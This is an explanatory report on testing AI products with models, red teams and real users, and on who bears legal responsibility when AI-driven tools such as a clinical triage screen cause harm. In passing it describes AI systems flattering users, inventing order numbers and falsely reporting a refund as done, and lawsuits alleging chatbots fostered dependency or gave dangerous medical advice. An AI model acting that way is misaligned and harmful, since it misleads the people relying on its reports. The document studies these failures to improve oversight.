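Even the direction of the error is hard to predict for flattery, because the audits of APIs and chat products found differences in both directions. The harm also depends on the subject, since praising a plan to stop taking medication could be fatal, while overpraising a poem does little harm.

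### Finding an ability and failing to find one

One verified success shows that a model can do something, at least in the configuration tested, and later failures don't disprove it. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides usable help with a chemical weapon. A single such case may justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen.

A series of failed attacks shows much less. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of attempts. The chance that 300 independent tests all produce no dangerous answer is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no dangerous answer in 300 tests can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but only if the tests resemble real attempts. An attacker who tried 300 times at a 1% rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so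 they may succeed sooner.

The product can also add an ability that the model lacked. A model without tools may fail every time it is asked for a private person's home address because the address wasn't in its training data. With web search, it might find the address in seconds. Code execution, access to files and more time to work can have similar effects. McDermid and colleagues doubt that developers can make a strong case that a model can't cause serious harm in any realistic setting, since nobody fully understands how such large models work.

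Showing that a model has an ability doesn't show that it will cause harm, though. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that would-be bioterrorists could already find information online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. A test that scores written answers covers only some of these steps. Newer models may help with more of them, but evaluators would have to test that separately.

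### The same advice for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety rating depends on knowing who the user is. They asked three 2025 models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, health and finance questions based on Reddit posts but without personal details. People who had worked in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

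Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The typical rating for a generic user was 5, or "safe". For people with low vulnerability it was 5 or 6. For those with medium vulnerability it fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on finance, and for those with high vulnerability it fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The generic rating therefore greatly overstated how safe the answers were for highly vulnerable people, and slightly understated it for some people with low vulnerability.

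Real users might give the model some of this information themselves. In a second study, the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new answers. They took the facts either from a list of what regular chatbot users said they would mention or from a list of what the professionals considered most relevant. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. The choice of list made no significant difference. For health questions, the two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

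The size of these differences is uncertain because the researchers didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts. They consider the same pattern across three models and two subjects some evidence that the ratings are reliable. But o3 rated everything, so a bias in o3 could produce the same pattern. For example, o3 might mark down almost any advice after reading about someone's illness and debts. The study also involved no real users, so it can't show how many people would act on the advice or come to harm.

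### Testing the model, the product and its users

Evaluators can first test the model to find out how it fails, then test the configured product with its real instructions, tools and filters, and finally watch people use it. For a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, a model test might show that the model sometimes invents order numbers. The product test should then establish whether an invented number can trigger a payment. As Palia and colleagues point out, a message that the refund has gone through doesn't prove it, so the tester has to check the account records and whether the customer was entitled to the money. A test with customers would show whether they notice a refund for the wrong order.

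McDermid and colleagues suggest linking upstream and downstream work by taking the general failures found in a model and asking what each could cause in a particular setting. They present this as a subject for research, not an established method. Palia and colleagues propose recording which parts of the tested system match the product, which differ, and which future changes would require new tests. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such a record improves decisions, and that companies might fill it in as a formality.

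The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried evaluating AI at three levels in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes model testing to confirm what a system can do, red teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to study regular use. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report a pilot with seven applications from five organizations in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). The tasks were to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan meals and plan travel.

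NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk that the output is invalid or unreliable. Each application had a different task, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
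| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Model testing gave a lower risk than field testing for travel and the TV series, but a higher one for meals. Some of the measures differed between levels, because only the tests with people included questionnaires. But trained annotators answered one risk question at every level, and their answers showed the same pattern across the three tasks. For meals, that question's score was 9.00 in model testing and 1.88 in field testing.

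The choice of prompts may explain much of this. NIST used only eight fixed prompts for meals, including some about nut allergies and coeliac disease and a request for hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users may have made easier requests. *Branching Out* (2025), which describes the scoring method, cautions that the pilot scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty and shouldn't be used to rank models.

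Each of the three applications gets an overall score equal to its highest score across the three levels. This rule is cautious because a good result with ordinary users can't offset a bad one elsewhere. The overall score therefore doesn't estimate typical harm. For example, the meal planner gets 6.30 even though its field test went much better.

The pilot's field test probably also left out each product's own layout, warnings and buttons, because NIST reached the applications through an API and people used them in NIST's own test environment.

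ARIA is still at an early stage. NIST originally said that field tests might involve several thousand people, but the pilot produced only 508 annotated dialogues across all levels, and these seem to be the only ARIA results published so far. ARIA doesn't certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. On September 18, 2026, NIST published a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft on designing evaluations for an organization's own needs, was open for comment until October. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a separate NIST programme that tests models on hidden data, starting with image analysis.

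### The cost of testing with people

Testing every product with people may be too slow, because the model could change before the results arrive. In ARIA, 18 months passed between the pilot's plan and its report. A company with 20 products and monthly model updates would need 240 user tests a year to test every combination. Kempermann and colleagues also warn that covering large numbers of users and situations may be impractical.

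Small tests can detect large changes. Suppose a company compares an old version of its product with a new one by showing each participant one wrong answer. With about 200 participants in total, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who accept the answer. It would need nearly 800 for the same chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%.

Not every product needs testing with users. Palia and colleagues recommend more detailed reporting when a decision could cause severe or irreversible harm or when its effects are uncertain, and the same rule could apply to testing. Kempermann and colleagues would prioritize vulnerable people in high-stakes situations. For example, a company could test its medication app with patients but rely on automated tests for its film recommendations.

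Some of the earlier evidence also remains useful when the model changes. The company can immediately rerun automated tests of the configured product and put the new error rate and the acceptance rates from its last user test into the error formula from the first section. It needs a new user test only if the errors have become much rarer or more convincing. Testing with simulated users is quicker, but as the medical trial showed, they can behave very differently from people.

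*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) offers a checklist for red-teaming scenarios that evaluators can also adapt for user tests. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that field tests are less likely than benchmarks to leak into training data, because nobody can easily predict what thousands of people will type. A field test might therefore stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions.

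Organizations other than large technology companies can also test their tools with users. Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduces case studies from the development sector, where organizations ask whether their tools work as intended, engage users and improve outcomes. These examples don't show that the organizations could repeat their evaluations every month. A company that can't test a new version with people in time can keep the old one for high-stakes uses or release the new one to a small group and monitor the results.

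## Who is responsible for risk that arises in the product

Suppose a woman phones her clinic with jaw pain and nausea. The nurse types the symptoms into a triage tool, which the clinic bought from a small software firm. The firm built the tool on a much larger company's language model. The screen shows "Routine appointment" in a green box, with "96% confident" below it. The nurse books a visit for Thursday, and on Wednesday the woman has a heart attack.

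In this invented case, all four parties could have prevented the mistake. The model's maker could have trained it to treat such symptoms as urgent. The software firm could have left out the percentage or made the nurse go through a list of warning signs first. The clinic could have allowed more time for each call, and the nurse could have asked more questions.

The four parties didn't all know the same things, though. The model maker's tests had shown that the model was overconfident on medical questions. The software firm read this in the documentation but kept the percentage because clinics liked it in demonstrations. The clinic knew that its nurses took 80 calls a shift, and the nurse saw only the green box.

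Who is responsible for the mistake depends on whether a regulator or a court is deciding. A regulator checks whether each company followed the rules and can act before anyone gets hurt. A court decides who must compensate the woman afterwards. A company could follow every rule and still have to pay her, or it could be fined heavily for breaking the rules without her receiving any of the money.

### The EU's division of duties

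The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The large company is therefore the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the triage system, and the clinic is the deployer. The nurse works under the clinic's authority and so has no separate role. If the woman had asked a chatbot at home, there would have been no deployer.

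The EU AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which include systems for emergency patient triage. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that explain the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

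Making users aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. The veterinary radiologists in the first section still responded to the red triangle after the researchers had cautioned them about the tool's confidence figures. The duty to design for effective oversight is stronger, and a firm that displayed a percentage it knew was inflated would struggle to show that it had met that duty. The clinic would have to explain how a nurse with 80 calls a shift had enough support.

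Neither would have to do so yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example. A triage tool could belong to either group, since the Act lists emergency triage as a stand-alone use but diagnostic software often counts as a medical device. The firm would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. Until then, the EU's existing medical device rules may still apply to the tool.

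### Becoming a provider by changing a system

A clinic can also become a provider under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A clinic that set up a general office chatbot to triage emergencies would meet the last condition and take on the provider's duties.

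The original provider then has to help. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. But the original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The company that knows most about the system's failures could therefore avoid this duty to describe them by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

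A change to the display might count as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Suppose the software firm had included a compulsory list of warning signs to meet the oversight requirement, and the clinic switched it off to save time. The model and its answers would stay the same, but the system might no longer comply.

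The threshold for becoming the provider of a general-purpose model is different. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a rough test that sets the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. A system prompt or a green box uses no training compute, so the software firm wouldn't pass this threshold however strongly these features influenced nurses, though it would still be responsible as the provider of the triage system.

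Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. Article 55 also requires makers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

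In the invented case, the model maker seems to have met its duty to inform, because its documentation mentioned the overconfidence. Once the high-risk rules apply, the model maker and the software firm will also have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

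### Compensation in Europe

The AI Act doesn't entitle the woman to compensation. She could seek it under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. She wouldn't have to prove that the software firm was careless, only that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product works, how the company presented it, and how people could be expected to use it. A display that overstates the model's reliability could therefore be part of the defect, even if the model made no more mistakes than competing models.

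The woman could also sue the model maker as the manufacturer of a component. The model maker would not be liable if it showed that the defect came from the design of the finished tool, so it would blame the green box, while the firm would blame the model's wrong answer. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

The nurse's mistake wouldn't reduce what the companies owe the injured person, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. National law may let the companies recover part of the money from the clinic. The injured person's claim against the clinic would depend on national rules about negligence and medical care. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

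Evidence would be hard to get, because only the companies have records of which model version ran and what the nurse saw. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a company that ignored the rules on oversight could therefore find it harder to defend itself.

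Protection could vary between countries. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on existing law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive where they can. Countries also have some freedom to decide whether companies are liable for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. If the clinic's tool was already on the market in November 2026, the 1985 directive would apply instead, and lawyers dispute whether it covers software.

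### When the screen decides whether software is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that helps health professionals make decisions if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on those conditions.

Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. To make that review possible, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software used, explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and point out any missing patient data. It also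 advises putting the most important information first, since too much can overload people.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, includes two examples that differ mainly in what the professional can see.

| | Cancer drug tool | Depression treatment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ranked list of treatments, based on a database of clinical studies | Ranked list of treatments, based on a database of clinical studies |
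| Full reports of the studies | Identified for the user | Not available |
| Studies that best match the patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the drug's labelling | Shown | Not shown |
| Regulated as a device | No | Yes |

A company could in principle use the same ranking method in both tools and get a different legal status by changing what the screen shows. The form of the recommendation also matters, because a list of options can be exempt but a specific instruction generally can't. The FDA doesn't plan to enforce the device rules, however, when only one option is clinically appropriate. The crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues gives some support to the distinction between options and instructions, since people followed a biased model's recommendations but not its flags.

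The clinic's triage tool probably wouldn't be exempt, however thoroughly it explained its recommendations. The FDA holds that professionals, including nurses, are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning when they must decide urgently. A tool that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain may escape enforcement, but one for acute back pain after an injury would not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained exactly when a decision becomes time-critical.

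The legal test is whether the software is intended to let professionals review a recommendation, but many may not do so, just as many people in the citation experiments never opened the source links. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises developers who want to avoid device regulation to invest in interface transparency. This is sensible legal advice, but it could encourage a company to add an explanation that makes nurses more likely to accept wrong answers, and the tool would then get less scrutiny even though it was more dangerous.

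The guidance partly addresses this by saying that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their design meets the condition. A useful test would give nurses some wrong recommendations and count how many they accept, because checking only that the right information is on the screen wouldn't show whether it helps them.

The guidance calls for enough information to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but a language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients counts as a device, though under other policies the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

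The guidance isn't binding, and its only citation for automation bias is a 2004 conference paper. Newer experiments support the concern that people follow wrong advice, but they suggest that having time to check it isn't enough. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) says the January changes allow more products onto the market without FDA review. The changes don't protect the makers of these products from lawsuits, and patients can also sue a clinic for malpractice.

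### Lawsuits over chatbot design

The best-known American lawsuits concern chatbots that people use at home. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed.

Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect came from its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged design faults included a lack of age checks and reporting tools. The court hadn't yet heard evidence, so it didn't decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. The parties have since agreed to settle, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*.

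Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between design and expression "completely nonsensical". He argues that design choices are part of the developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The experiments in earlier sections suggest that the second point is only partly right. Researchers can test the display layer separately from the content. The product layer is harder to separate, because a system prompt that makes a character more affectionate is a design choice that works entirely through the character's words. Separating design from content in an experiment also doesn't settle whether the US Constitution protects a design choice as speech.

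The court also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker. Google told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that it didn't create, design or manage the app or any part of it. Goldman worries that the court's reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for every product built on it, and that model makers might respond by refusing to let others build on their models. But Garcia alleged that Google had initially built the model and substantially participated in integrating it into the app, so the ruling doesn't establish that selling access to a model through an API is enough to make a company liable.

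In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blame ChatGPT for his death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarizes their argument that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused the death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

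His history matters for deciding what caused his death. The number of referrals is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether the referrals had any effect or what the chatbot wrote between them. A court would need to examine the whole conversation, as OpenAI itself recommends.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Raine is one of them. None of the cases appears to have produced a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

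Whether a platform legally counts as a product may matter less than it seems. In K.G.M. v. Meta, a social media case, the judge decided the platforms weren't products, so the jury never considered the product liability claims. The plaintiffs still won on negligence, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. Negligence can cover the same design features, but the plaintiff must prove the company was careless. Other California courts have disagreed about whether platforms are products.

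Plaintiffs also emphasize design because Section 230, a federal law, protects online companies from many claims over content that other people post. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that the strategy from the Meta cases will reappear in Nippon Life v. OpenAI, which accuses OpenAI of the unauthorized practice of law.

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also allege that it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. A false advertising claim depends on what a company told the public and whether it was true, so it doesn't require settling the argument about products. The triage firm could face a similar claim if it advertised its percentages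 as reliable.

Some newer lawsuits resemble the triage case more closely. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept their daughter alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Both allegations are unproven, but in neither case did a nurse review the chatbot's output before the user made a decision.

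### California's rules for companion chatbots

A legislature can also require an interface to show certain things. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, defined as those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It puts duties on the company that operates the chatbot, whether or not that company made the model.

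If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must show a clear notice that it is AI. The operator must also have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must show them a message at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, suggesting a break and reminding them that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

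An advantage of such rules is that anyone can check whether the notice appears, so a family doesn't have to persuade a court that the whole design was defective. But a teenager who has four 40-minute conversations a day might never see the reminder, depending on what counts as a continuing interaction. Someone can also depend on a chatbot while knowing that it is software. Displaying the notices doesn't relieve an operator of its other legal duties, so it can still face a claim over its design.

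SB 243 wouldn't help the woman in the triage case, because the clinic's tool isn't a companion chatbot. A similar rule for clinical software could require a notice such as "Check for chest pain, breathlessness and sweating before booking a routine appointment". That would be more useful than a general warning about AI, though nurses who saw it 80 times a shift might stop reading it.

### Model maker, product builder or clinic

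The argument for holding the model maker responsible is that it has run more tests than its customers could afford, and one improvement to its model can reach thousands of products. It may also be the only company with enough money to pay for serious harm. But it may never have seen the green box, and it can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. If it had to pay for every product's mistakes, it might stop selling to small medical firms or forbid health uses altogether.

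The software firm chose the green box and could test the tool with nurses before selling it, so it is the natural party to answer for a misleading display. The firm has less control over the model, whose behaviour can change under the same API name, as GPT-5's apparently did in 2025. A small firm might also go bankrupt before the woman received any compensation. When one company makes the model and runs the product, as with Grok's image editing on X, it can't pass responsibility to a supplier.

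The clinic knows its patients and staff, and only it can decide how many calls a nurse takes. Holding the clinic responsible encourages it to buy carefully and watch for mistakes. However, it can't tell from a sales demonstration that a model is overconfident, and it may have no right to inspect the model or change the screen.

An invented example shows why dividing the blame is difficult. Suppose 200 clinics each use the tool for 5,000 calls a year. The tool recommends care that isn't urgent enough in 2% of those million calls, and nurses accept 60% of those recommendations.

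| Change | Wrong recommendations | Share that nurses accept | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |
| Better model | 15,000 | 60% | 9,000 |
| Better screen | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| Better training at one clinic | 20,000 | 45% at that clinic | 11,985 |
| Better model and screen | 15,000 | 40% | 6,000 |

The better model prevents 3,000 errors and the better screen prevents 4,000, but together they prevent only 6,000 because either change alone would prevent the same 1,000 errors. Each of the original 12,000 errors required both a wrong recommendation and a nurse who accepted it, so no calculation can assign each error to a single company. This supports rules that let the patient recover full damages from one company and leave the companies to divide the cost.

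They could settle those shares in advance by contract. The model maker's contract with the software firm could require notice of model changes, forbid the display of unreliable percentages and specify who pays for which failure. A contract with the clinic could set a maximum number of calls per nurse. These terms would work better if the companies separately tested the model, the product and how nurses use it, as NIST tried to do in its ARIA pilot, because they would then have evidence about which part had failed.

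Contracts tend to favour the stronger party, though. A large model maker can offer standard terms that disclaim medical uses, and a small firm may have to accept them. Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract can't limit what the companies owe the injured woman. The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of tools and components. These could help small firms know what to ask for.

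The most convincing division makes each party responsible for what it controls. The model maker would have to disclose known failures and fix those that affect many products. The software firm would have to test the display with nurses, and the clinic would have to provide the time and training that the test assumed. In the invented case, the software firm looks most at fault, because it knew about the overconfidence and controlled the percentage. If the model maker had hidden its test results, it would bear much of that blame instead.

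### Whether human oversight shifts the blame

All of these arrangements leave a person to approve the answer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it can then make a flawed system seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. In the triage case, the software firm could point to the line "The nurse makes the final decision" in its manual, although its own display had led the nurse to the wrong decision.

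People can be blamed for an automated system's failure even when they had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The problem may be worse with AI agents, since people who approve one action after another seem to pay less attention over time.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would review that justification before the agency could use the system. He was writing about governments, but a hospital could apply the same standard to a tool it wants to buy.

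Defenders of human oversight can reply that the errors would remain without the nurse. A nurse may hear that a caller is short of breath even if nobody has typed it into the tool. The evidence also shows that oversight varies with the design, so poor results with one screen don't prove that people can never oversee AI. And a requirement for oversight doesn't have to put the blame on the user. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to make effective oversight possible, so a nurse's predictable mistake can be evidence against the provider.

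In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts much of the evidence that human overseers are unreliable, but proposes designing institutions to account for this instead of giving up on oversight. He also finds that the AI Act doesn't clearly define developers' oversight duties. This weakens the reply based on Article 14, since a firm could claim to have met a vague duty by providing a training video and an "Override" button.

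Measuring how often nurses catch the software's errors would make the duty more definite. The software firm could test nurses on realistic calls, some with wrong recommendations, using the actual screen and workload, and publish the share of wrong recommendations they accept. If 60% of trained nurses accept a particular wrong answer, it is hard to call one of them careless for doing the same. If only 5% accept it, a court would have more reason to ask what a nurse who accepted it did differently and whether the clinic had given that nurse enough time.
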